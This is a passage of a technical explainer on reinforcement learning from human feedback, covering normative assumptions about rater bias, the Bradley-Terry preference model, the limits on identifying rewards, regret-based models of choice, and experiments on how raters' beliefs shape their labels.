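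Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is in each situation. In support, they point out that cultures differ over what counts as rational, and that people sometimes change their minds about it when someone argues with them. Even without the conjecture, simplicity does not favour a sensible reward function over its negative.

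Yet people do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some beliefs, not learned from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions* and think a few modest ones might be enough to infer the rest from data. Ruling out a rater who deliberately picks the worst answer is easy because nobody believes in such a rater, but assumptions are harder to choose when two explanations are both plausible.

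### A taste for length or a bias towards it

Consider a more ordinary rater, who picks the longer answer 70% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. She may value the extra detail. Or she may be in a hurry and take length as a sign of effort, though she would be just as happy with the shorter answer if she read both carefully. Let v be the value she places on the extra length and b her bias towards it, both on the scale of a reward model's scores. The chance that she picks the longer answer is

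$$P(\text{longer})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v+b)}}$$

For this to be 70%, v + b must be about 0.85. A million comparisons would determine the sum very precisely, but not how it splits between v and b. If the developer could choose a split and reward length only at its true value v, the trained policy would depend heavily on that choice. The last column below shows the result when the KL penalty strength β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to write either answer.

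| Explanation | v | b | Rater picks longer | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for length | 0.85 | 0 | 70% | Longer answer, about 4,800 to 1 |
| Bias only | 0 | 0.85 | 70% | No preference |
| Dislike of length, outweighed by bias | −0.5 | 1.35 | 70% | Shorter answer, about 150 to 1 |

An ordinary reward model uses the first row. It has no term for b, so it treats every consistent pattern in raters' choices as something they want. In practice, reward models learn to favour longer responses, and developers who correct for this have decided that at least part of the effect is bias.

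To help with that decision, the developer could tell the rater about the effect, give her more time and ask again. Suppose she now picks the longer answer only half the time. Most people would conclude, probably rightly, that the first result was mostly bias, but this assumes that a careful choice is a better guide to her values than a quick one. She might also have switched because the warning made her suspicious of long answers. The second round has the same two unknowns as the first, so the developer still has to decide which round to trust.

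### Do simple assumptions about error suffice?

Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2017 experiments, discusses this difficulty in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" version of the problem, computing power is unlimited and a table lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thinks even this version is wide open. Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces what the person does. To do better than the person, a system also needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano calls this model of human error "the main affair" and doubts that writing it down would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

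The practical reply is that developers have managed with very simple models of error. Christiano and colleagues trained robots to walk in 2017 by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a similar model, in which a rater either follows an "ideal value" or labels at random. If the rater above guesses on a fifth of her comparisons, she must favour the longer answer 75% of the time on the rest, since 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%. Random errors pull the rate towards 50% but never past it, so with enough data the more frequent choice is still the one the rater prefers. InstructGPT's raters preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. Raters who had neither supplied training data nor gone through OpenAI's screening preferred them at about the same rate.

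Christiano accepts much of this. Of narrow domains, where people behave more or less rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right, he writes, "So far this has been good enough." He expects the approach to work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Comparisons also avoid part of his objection about imitation. The raters in 2017 could not have controlled the robot's joints well enough to make it flip, but they could recognize a good backflip, so the trained robot could outperform them. With comparisons, the limit is how well raters can judge a task, and they can often judge it much better than they can perform it.

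The reply still depends on a normative assumption that raters' errors are random and anything they do consistently reflects what they want. High win rates cannot confirm this assumption when they come from the same kind of choice. If raters are biased towards length, longer answers will earn higher scores in training and then win more comparisons in the evaluation. In Anthropic's 2022 data, workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. The researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. If errors are assumed to be random, this consistent habit means that those workers wanted convincing fake links. Bai and colleagues did not accept it as a preference. They called such links "probably one of the simplest possible 'lies' to debunk", applying a standard of honesty that they had set before the workers made any choices.

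## The Bradley-Terry model: how choices become numbers and what the numbers leave open

Even if raters' consistent choices reflect what they want, a developer still has to turn those choices into numbers. A rater who picks one goldfish poem over another only ranks the two, but training a policy requires scores with definite gaps between them. The Bradley-Terry model infers those gaps from how often raters choose each answer. Several recent proofs show how much of the resulting scale comes from the raters and how much comes from the formula.

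### The formula and its origins

If two answers to the same prompt have scores r_A and r_B, the model puts the chance that a rater prefers A at

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The probability that raters choose one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores. The higher-scored response is chosen 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 98% when it is 4, while a gap of zero gives each response an even chance. Conversely, if raters choose A over B with probability p, A's score minus B's is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)).

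The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the underlying idea in 1927. He wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as how strongly a statement supports or opposes capital punishment. To do this, he had people compare items two at a time. He assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and that people pick whichever item makes the stronger impression. Economists call this a *random-utility model*. A rater picks A over B when r_A + ε_A is greater than r_B + ε_B, where r is the fixed part of an impression and ε is the random part.

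Thurstone gave the random parts a normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if they come independently from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of a value below z is exp(−e^(−z)). Write d for the gap r_A − r_B. A wins whenever ε_B is less than ε_A + d, and averaging the chance of that over all values of ε_A gives

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon}e^{-e^{-\varepsilon}}\cdot e^{-e^{-(\varepsilon+d)}}\,d\varepsilon=\int_0^\infty e^{-t(1+e^{-d})}\,dt=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

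with t standing for e^(−ε). Nothing about raters singles out the Gumbel distribution. Its attraction is that the answer comes out so simply.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the formula in the 1920s to work out the strength of players from tournament results, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it again in 1952. Chess ratings still use it on a different scale, so a gap of 1 between two reward-model scores corresponds to about 174 Elo points. In 1959, Duncan Luce derived the same formula by assuming that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available, without referring to impressions. His assumption means that each option has a positive weight, e^r in the formula above, and that people choose it in proportion to that weight.

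### Fitting the scores

Developers fit the reward model by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choices raters actually made:

$$L(r)=-\sum_{i}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x_i,\,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,\,y_i^{-})\right)}}$$

Here y⁺ is the answer the rater chose for prompt x, and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected. If the network scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. Equal scores add 0.69, and scoring the rejected answer 2 points higher adds 2.13. The comparisons that the network currently gets wrong therefore have the most influence on training.

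Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 80 choose A. Widening the gap between A's score and B's lowers the loss on those 80 choices and raises it on the other 20. The total loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, where the model predicts that 80% of raters choose A. But preference datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair, and widening the gap always lowers the loss on a single choice. The gap stays finite because the same network has to score thousands of other answers and because developers stop training at some point. In practice, the size of the gap depends on which pairs the network treats as similar and how often raters agreed across them.

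### When no scores fit

Suppose raters prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The gaps in score are 1.386 and 0.847, which add up to 2.233, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will prefer A to C 90.3% of the time. Thurstone's normal curve gives 91.4% from the same two rates. Telling those predictions apart would take thousands of comparisons, so data like these are weak evidence about which curve is right.

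If the observed rate for A over C is only 60%, no scores can fit all three rates. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores predict 67%, 57% and 73%, each off by about 13 points. Changing the curve would not help, because any model that gives each answer one score and makes wider gaps more decisive must put A over C at 80% or more if it fits the other two rates. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps.

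A rater can also go round in a circle. Imagine three goldfish poems and a rater who picks whichever poem does better on at least two of rhyme, humour and accuracy:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme | A | B | C |
| Humour | B | C | A |
| Accuracy | C | A | B |

A rater comparing three poems might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she chooses this way 70% of the time in each pair and the opposite way 30% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, and a developer who sees only the scores would conclude that she has no preference between any of the poems. Pooling choices from people with different tastes can produce the same cycle even if each person is consistent.

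Developers can check for failures of this kind by collecting repeated choices on all three pairs, but they cannot do so with the usual dataset of isolated pairs.

### What the size of a gap records

Consider two medical questions. For the first, the two candidate answers are identical except that one contains an obvious typo, and 99% of raters choose the clean one. For the second, one answer gives a dangerous dose of a drug. The error is hard to spot, so only 60% of raters choose the safe answer. The Bradley-Terry gaps are

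$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01}=4.6\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40}=0.41$$

A policy that can fix only one of these problems gets eleven times as much reward for removing the typo. The reward gap reflects how reliably people choose one answer over the other, not how much depends on the choice. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two near-unanimous choices, one over a spelling mistake and the other over false health advice, which the Bradley-Terry model has to treat as equally important.

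When a policy is trained with a KL penalty, these gaps affect how often it gives each answer. If the reference model is equally likely to write either answer and β is 1, the trained policy chooses between them with the same odds as the raters. It therefore gives the answer without the typo 99% of the time and the answer with the dangerous dose 40% of the time.

The choices also leave the overall level of scores for each prompt open. Add 3 to every score for the goldfish prompt and subtract 10 from every score for a question about tax, and no predicted choice changes, because a rater only compares answers to the same prompt. More generally, any function b(x) of the prompt cancels:

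$$\big[r(x,y_1)+b(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+b(x)\big]=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

This is harmless in ordinary single-answer training. The policy doesn't affect which prompt it gets, so b(x) changes every policy's average reward by the same amount. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all language models identically exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus some b(x), with the same multiple for every prompt.

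The free constant limits what a developer can read into a score. If a poem scores 3 and an answer about tax scores 1, no comparison in the data shows that the poem is better. A developer who applies a single cut-off to answers to many prompts is relying on differences in score level between prompts, which raters never judged and which come from the network's architecture and training.

### What unlimited choices would fix

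In tasks with a sequence of steps, such as the 2017 robot experiments, preferences leave more of the reward function undetermined than a constant for each prompt. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which changes to the reward function would leave different kinds of data unchanged. They assumed unlimited data, a finite number of states and actions, and raters who behave just as the model describes.

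One such change is *potential shaping*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the state that follows. Take the thermostat, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, and suppose it earns 1 for every minute that begins with the room at the right temperature. Let the potential be 0 for a cold room and 10 for a room at the right temperature.

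| What happens in the minute | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cold room stays cold | 0 | 0 |
| Cold room warms up | 0 | 9 |
| Right temperature holds | 1 | 0 |
| Room cools down | 1 | −9 |

For any run that starts cold, the original and shaped rewards give identical returns, even though they look like different goals. The original rewards comfort minute by minute, while the shaped version gives a reward when the room warms up and takes it back when the room cools. Warming the room at once and keeping it warm earns 9 under both, and doing so a minute later earns 8.1 under both. The potential of each later state is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the potential of the starting state, so shaping of this kind never changes which policy is best.

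Here, a "run" is a complete episode from a starting state, and a "clip" is any stretch of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove the following.

| Unlimited data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| The exact return of every run (Theorem 3.7) | Shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state; rewards for steps that no run can reach |
| Bradley-Terry choices between clips of any length (3.8) | Only rewards for steps that can't happen |
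| Bradley-Terry choices between runs (3.9) | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards for steps that no run can reach |
| Error-free choices between clips of any length (3.10) | The scale of the rewards, rewards for steps that can't happen and, in some tasks, everything except the order of single-step rewards and which of them are zero |
| Error-free choices between runs (3.11) | At least the scale, plus everything left open by Bradley-Terry choices between runs |

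The second row is surprising because noisy choices between clips determine more about the reward than exact totals for complete runs do. Totals for complete runs can't distinguish the original thermostat reward from the shaped one, but choices between clips can, because a clip can isolate a single step. Under the original reward, a minute of steady warmth earns 1 and a minute of steady cold earns 0, while under the shaped reward both earn 0.

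The last two rows are less precise. Error-free choices between clips leave more of the reward undetermined in some tasks than in others, and Skalse and colleagues give both extremes. For choices between runs, they prove only a minimum for how much is left undetermined.

### Why errors carry information

Choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model reveal more about the rewards than error-free choices of the same kind, even though they include mistakes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what error-free choices leave out. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some amount. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who never makes mistakes prefers the win to safety and safety to the loss in both cases, so the choices are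 the same even though the best action differs. These choices contain only *ordinal* information, the ranking of the outcomes, while the decision to gamble depends on *cardinal* information about how much better the win is.

The example also works without chance. Suppose one route to a goal takes one step with a penalty of 10, and another takes two steps with a penalty of 4 each. The two-step route is better because its total penalty is 8. If its steps have a penalty of 6 each, the total is 12 and the one-step route is better. A rater who compares single steps will prefer the steps with the smaller penalty in both cases.

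Under the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate indicates how far apart two clips are in value, because raters make more mistakes when the gap is small. But this works only if errors follow the model's formula. If a rater makes mistakes 10% of the time whether the gap is tiny or enormous, her error rate can't be used to estimate the gap. The 2017 experiments assumed that a small share of choices had errors of this kind. Skalse and colleagues say that many other kinds of noise also don't allow the size of the gap to be recovered.

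Even if the formula is right, large reward gaps can be hard to measure. In the gamble above, raters would mistakenly prefer safety to a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and to a win of 9 about once in 8,000. No dataset repeats one comparison often enough to measure that difference. Less careful raters would make it easier to measure. If their errors shrank every gap to a tenth of its size, they would choose the win 75% of the time when it is 11 and 71% of the time when it is 9, and a few thousand comparisons could distinguish those rates.

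Bradley-Terry scores measure value relative to the rater's unreliability, so they have no unit of their own. If two groups have the same values but one rates carefully and the other is tired, the careful group's choices will produce larger score gaps. A policy trained on those scores will then follow the group's preferences more strongly under the same KL penalty.

### The missing constant

How fully choices between clips determine the reward depends on which clips the rater compares. Skalse and colleagues prove that these choices can determine the reward for every possible step, while Knox and colleagues prove that they can fail to identify even the best policy. Both proofs are correct because they cover different sets of comparisons.

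In Knox and colleagues' example, an agent in a grid loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is the shortest path. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes each step earn 1 point, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. As with the zero point in the 2017 experiments, this change can't be detected from choices between clips of equal length, even though it reverses the purpose of the task.

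Skalse and colleagues allow clips of different lengths, including a clip with no steps, which they use in their proof. An empty clip has a total reward of 0, so the log-odds of preferring a single step to an empty clip are proportional to the reward for that step, which fixes the zero point. A person can't easily make this comparison, because they would have to judge whether a one-second video is better than no video. Comparing complete runs of different lengths would also reveal the constant in the grid, because adding 2 per step raises the total by 20 for a ten-step run and by 10 for a five-step run.

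The constant is harmless when every episode has the same length or never ends. In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 2 per step adds 20 to every run, whatever the agent does. Fixing the length of episodes, as Christiano and colleagues did for their robots, may therefore prevent the constant from doing harm as well as hide information from the agent. Knox and colleagues suggest that the practice may partly be a response to this weakness. In their own grid experiments, the standard model performed extremely badly when episodes could end early, unless they added a stopgap for the constant.

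This problem usually doesn't arise for language models because the episode ends after a single answer. It may return if developers add up a reward model's scores over a conversation. The constant b(x) then matters, because the policy's answers influence both which prompts come next and how many there are. If most of the constants were positive, the policy could raise its total score by prolonging the conversation.

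Developers also can't infer the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from choices between single answers. Suppose a chatbot can answer now for a reward of 6, or ask a clarifying question worth 0 and then give an answer worth 10. Asking is better with a discount factor of 0.9 (9 against 6) and worse with 0.5 (5 against 6). Knox and colleagues point out that choices between single steps are the same under both discount factors, so the developer has to choose one.

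Knox and colleagues propose a different model of choice, in which raters respond to *regret*, meaning how much return an agent gives up by not acting optimally. In two clips from the grid, the agent loses 2 points, but it walks towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. The standard model predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either clip. The regret model predicts that they will usually prefer the first, because every step in it is optimal. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices of this kind are enough to identify the best policies, even if raters make no errors and the discount factor is unknown. In the gamble example, a rater who responds to regret prefers gambling whenever it was the right decision, even in a clip where the gamble lost. The model makes the strong assumption that raters recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, and Knox and colleagues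 acknowledge that this will be less true where raters have little expertise.

### When the environment changes

Regret has another drawback, which follows from a theorem about using a learned reward in a new environment. Suppose turning on the heater warms the room only half the time, because the window may be open. One reward function gives 1 when the room warms and 0 when it doesn't, and a second does the reverse. Turning on the heater is worth 0.5 on average under either. If someone then fixes the window and the heater works 90% of the time, turning it on is worth 0.9 under the first function and 0.1 under the second.

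Data that depend only on the average value of actions fit both functions equally well. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 extends the example to every state and action where the new environment behaves differently from the old one. Whatever average values we choose for those actions in the new environment, some reward function produces them and still fits the original data perfectly.

The theorem applies to data that can be calculated from a *Q-function*, which gives the average return from taking an action in a state and then following some policy. This covers the main models of learning from demonstrations, whether the demonstrator acts optimally or makes errors of the Bradley-Terry kind. It also covers Knox and colleagues' regret, which they calculate from a Q-function. It does not cover ordinary choices between clips, because a rater's choice between a clip where the room warms up and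 one where it stays cold can distinguish the two reward functions. It also does not apply if the reward depends only on the state and action, not on what happens next.

Ordinary comparisons collected in one environment provide no information about rewards for steps that could not occur there. A reward model will still score those steps in a new environment, and Skalse and colleagues note that the scores depend mostly on how the learning algorithm generalises.

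### Two results on ordinal data

In 2025, two groups proved that training on ordinal data, which show which answer is better but not by how much, can produce the wrong language model. Whitfill and Slocum's proof needs only two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a poem. Two developers agree about which answers are better, but the first cares more about medicine and the second about poetry. They supply identical comparisons, so any algorithm that uses only ordinal data will give them the same model, even though the first prefers model 1 and the second prefers model 2. This holds for any amount of error-free data.

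The proof assumes that the developer has to pick one of the two models. If a third model could give the better answer to both prompts, ordinal data would be enough to find it. So how much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often training forces a trade-off between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimization and found that the loss on 27 of them was higher at the end than at the start. They interpret this as evidence of trade-offs, though ordinary overfitting could also explain some of it.

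Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, build the trade-off into their picture of a language model. They suppose that pretraining has given the model a fixed set of strategies for answering, and that further training only changes which strategy it uses for which prompt. There are far more possible prompts than the model can tell apart, so it has to use the same strategy for prompts that would ideally get different ones. An example based on theirs, with three prompts that look alike to the model, shows why this matters:

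| Strategy | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Strategy C is the best overall, but A beats it on two prompts out of three, and C never comes first on any prompt. A method that counts wins will choose A. Zhao and colleagues argue that careful reasoning is often like C, since going back to check a step wastes time on most problems but prevents a wrong answer on a few. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human rater to choose between pairs of correct answers to 50 questions, and it usually chose the answer that didn't backtrack. Each of those choices is sensible for the question at hand, so the pattern is hard to correct by asking for more careful labels.

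Their main theorem is more general. For any pretrained model and any training method that uses only ordinal data, there are some values for which the trained model does worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free labels collected during training. The theorem describes the worst case, so it shows that no method can guarantee a good result from ordinal data alone, but it doesn't estimate how much a typical training run loses.

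Raters' errors create an exception to both theorems. If raters follow the standard Bradley-Terry formula and the developer can observe exact choice rates, those rates supply the missing cardinal information. Zhao and colleagues respond with a second theorem, which assumes that the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to its value, so that values of 4 and 1 produce an 80% preference for the first. This is also a Bradley-Terry model, with Luce's weights themselves as the values. The guarantee is even worse under this model, and the loss can grow in proportion to the number of strategies.

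The two versions predict the same choices and differ only in whether the value of an answer is its weight or the logarithm of its weight. With logarithms, the data can't determine a constant added to all the values for a prompt, which is harmless. With weights, the data can't determine a multiplier for each prompt, which breaks the condition that the scale be the same for every prompt. Suppose raters prefer strategy A by 4 to 1 on one prompt and strategy B by 3 to 1 on another, and the model has to use the same strategy for both. If A and B have values of 0.8 and 0.2 on the first prompt and 0.25 and 0.75 on the second, A has the higher total, 1.05 to 0.95. Dividing the first pair by 10 leaves every choice rate the same, but B now has the higher total, 0.77 to 0.33. The developer can't determine which version is right from any number of choices. Using the logarithm is a convention, and the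 claim that ordinary comparisons are enough to find the best policy depends on it.

Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a little cardinal data, for example by having raters flag especially bad answers or say how strong a preference is. They cite an earlier result on voting that a small number of numerical ratings is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor, and that this number grows much more slowly than the number of options. Raters could also call a tie unless one answer is clearly better, though this suits only tasks where a rough idea of success is enough.

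### Asking people how much they care

Whitfill and Slocum tried to collect the missing information. They showed five labelers more than 25,000 pairs of answers and asked how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The labelers reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing. The training target is then the stated amount, w, and the loss is the squared error:

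$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2$$

Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, payments have a natural zero and a unit that stays the same across prompts. But the payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's typical spread, so the data can't be used to compare how much different labelers care overall.

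They use the amounts to test the Bradley-Terry model in two ways. First, across all pairs, the distribution of amounts has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve, which they take as evidence against the model. This test is weak because the logistic curve describes how one rater's judgements of the *same* pair vary, and the model doesn't predict how much the gaps differ between pairs. Second, a model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. This suggests that choices miss something about strength of preference, but the model trained on amounts had the advantage of training in the units used for the test.

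The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment by Whitfill and Slocum. They compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labelers to say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for training on choices. The missing information therefore matters, although choices alone were usually enough to identify the preferred model, at least with only three prompts.

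With a full-sized chatbot, the gains were less clear. Training on amounts raised the win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 3.8% to 5.9%. On held-out pairs, the two methods gave the answer people preferred about equally often (51.6% for amounts, 51.1% for choices). Training on amounts did better where the answers differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse where they differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). Whitfill and Slocum wanted this tradeoff, but they relied partly on another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to decide which differences were substantive.

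## What a rater's choice reports

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't specify which two quantities a rater compares. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues took them to be the total rewards in two video clips, and most later work has done the same. But a rater may also consider where the behaviour is heading, whether it was sensible to try, or what a clumsy robot would do next, in which case the fitted numbers measure something other than reward.

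### Reward collected or decisions made

The total reward within a clip is its *partial return*. Knox and colleagues show its weakness with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. One clip shows the car heading for the wall and stops just before the crash. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash subtracts 100 points, a scrape subtracts 5 and nothing else affects the reward. The clip that stops before the crash contains no penalty, so the standard model predicts that 99% of raters will prefer it.

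The regret model also counts how the car's prospects change. When chance plays no part, regret is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(\text{start})-\big[R(\text{clip})+V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where R is the partial return and V* is the highest total the agent could still earn from that point on.

| | Car about to crash | Car that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Best total available at the start | 0 | −5 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
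| Best total available at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

A rater who responds to regret prefers the car that escapes, as most people presumably would.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants practised steering a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. The instructions said that reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, with smaller amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

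Since the researchers had taught participants the rewards, they could calculate each clip's partial return and regret exactly. They fitted only one number per model, the overall scale. On held-out choices, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for coin flips. The regret model thus assigned a probability of about 57% to a typical choice, and the partial-return model about 54%. The regret model fit the choices better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

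In a more direct check that held the difference in partial return fixed, people still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

The researchers then hid the rewards from the learning algorithm and tried to recover them from the choices. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though regret usually did slightly better. With 18 to 90 comparisons, regret led to near-optimal driving more often. The test favored partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without that batch, partial return produced policies worse than moving at random.

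### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If partial return describes people poorly, it is odd that systems built on it work so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. When choices follow regret, the usual fitting procedure learns each action's *optimal advantage*, which is the change in expected return from taking that action instead of the best one:

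$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

Q* is the Q-function for the best policy. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. In the grid where the agent loses 1 point per step, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, while a step away has an advantage of −2, because the agent loses one point for that step and another for the step back.

A developer who mistakes exact advantages for rewards still gets the right behaviour. The best possible total from any cell is 0, and the agent gets it by taking the best action every time. The discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. Training also tends to be faster, because each reward immediately reflects whether the step was good. Using advantages as rewards is potential shaping with V* as the potential.

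Fitted advantages are never exact, though, and comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine a constant added to every advantage. Suppose every number in the grid comes out 1.5 too high. A step towards the goal now earns 1.5 and a step away loses only 0.5, so an agent can gain a point per round trip by pacing back and forth without ever reaching the goal. An agent that took the highest-scoring step in each cell would still walk straight to the goal.

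Knox and colleagues compared these two uses of the fitted numbers in 1,080 runs on small grids, with choices generated by a program that followed regret. The two uses gave different results in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which use did better from whether the agent could profit by looping and whether the best policy ended the task. Adding clips that continue past the end of an episode, where there is no more reward to earn, brought the numbers closer to the right level but didn't remove the problem. The researchers warn that training often still gives the agent an arbitrary incentive to seek or avoid the end of its task.

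For language models, the regret interpretation changes what the score means without changing the training code. Developers usually train a chatbot on each reply separately, as if no conversation followed, and Knox and colleagues point out that developers rarely justify this. The practice makes sense if the score is an advantage, because the score then already reflects later turns. For example, a rater who looks ahead will prefer a clarifying question that leads to a much better answer over an adequate immediate answer, even though the question is worth nothing by itself. A chatbot trained one reply at a time will then learn to ask the question. However, the human evidence for regret comes from people judging delivery vans, and people judging chatbot replies may not look ahead in the same way.

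### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Regret measures behaviour against an agent that does everything right from then on. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) questions whether raters do, or should, imagine such an agent. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly and much worse if it sometimes swerves. Two raters who both want the car to arrive quickly and safely can therefore disagree because one trusts its steering more.

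In their model, raters calculate advantages for the agent they believe they are training. Suppose a risky step leads to a second decision, where the right move earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10, while a safe step earns nothing. A rater who expects the agent to choose correctly 80% of the time values the risky step at 6 and prefers it. If the trained agent chooses correctly only 40% of the time, the risky step is worth −2, and the rater's preference has trained the agent to take a step that is worse than the safe one.

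Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should ideally hold whatever beliefs lead to the best policy after training. They also prove that if a rater departs from this ideal by misestimating one action's long-run value by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 10δ. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps without error and that the policy is consistent with all of their comparisons.

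They also ran a simulation on a grid with cliffs, using agents that moved at random some of the time. When agents moved at random half the time, labels that assumed perfect control led to an average return of −8.45, and labels that assumed the correct amount of randomness led to −7.36. Labels that assumed the correct amount gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness tested. The exception was the 10% level, where labels that assumed perfect control did better (3.11 against 1.47).

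Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving. In each pair, one car was faster and the other more cautious. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed responses from 46 people in each group.

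People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more strongly than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Judging by their written comments, the crash video lowered people's opinion of the car, but it may also have made them think about accidents in general. The result shows that what raters see beforehand can change their choices, but it is weaker evidence that beliefs about the agent cause the change.

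If those beliefs matter, a developer could tell raters about the agent's known limitations or keep showing them its current behaviour. Otherwise, a label collected early in training may reflect what would have been best for a different agent.

### Fitting raters to the model

The usual response to a model that describes people badly is to find a better one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a study revised in April 2026, tried changing the people instead. They used the delivery van again and tested three methods:

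- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, but nobody told participants to use it. About 40 people took part in each condition, and choices moved significantly towards whichever quantity was on display.
- **Training.** Ten people learned to calculate partial return and ten learned to calculate regret, then practised using it with feedback. Both groups' choices moved significantly towards the model they had learned.
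- **Rewording the question.** Nine people saw the neutral wording, "Which path do you prefer?" Another nine had to say which path had "better immediate outcomes", and nine more which reflected "better decision-making". The wording about outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards partial return. The shift towards regret was not significant.

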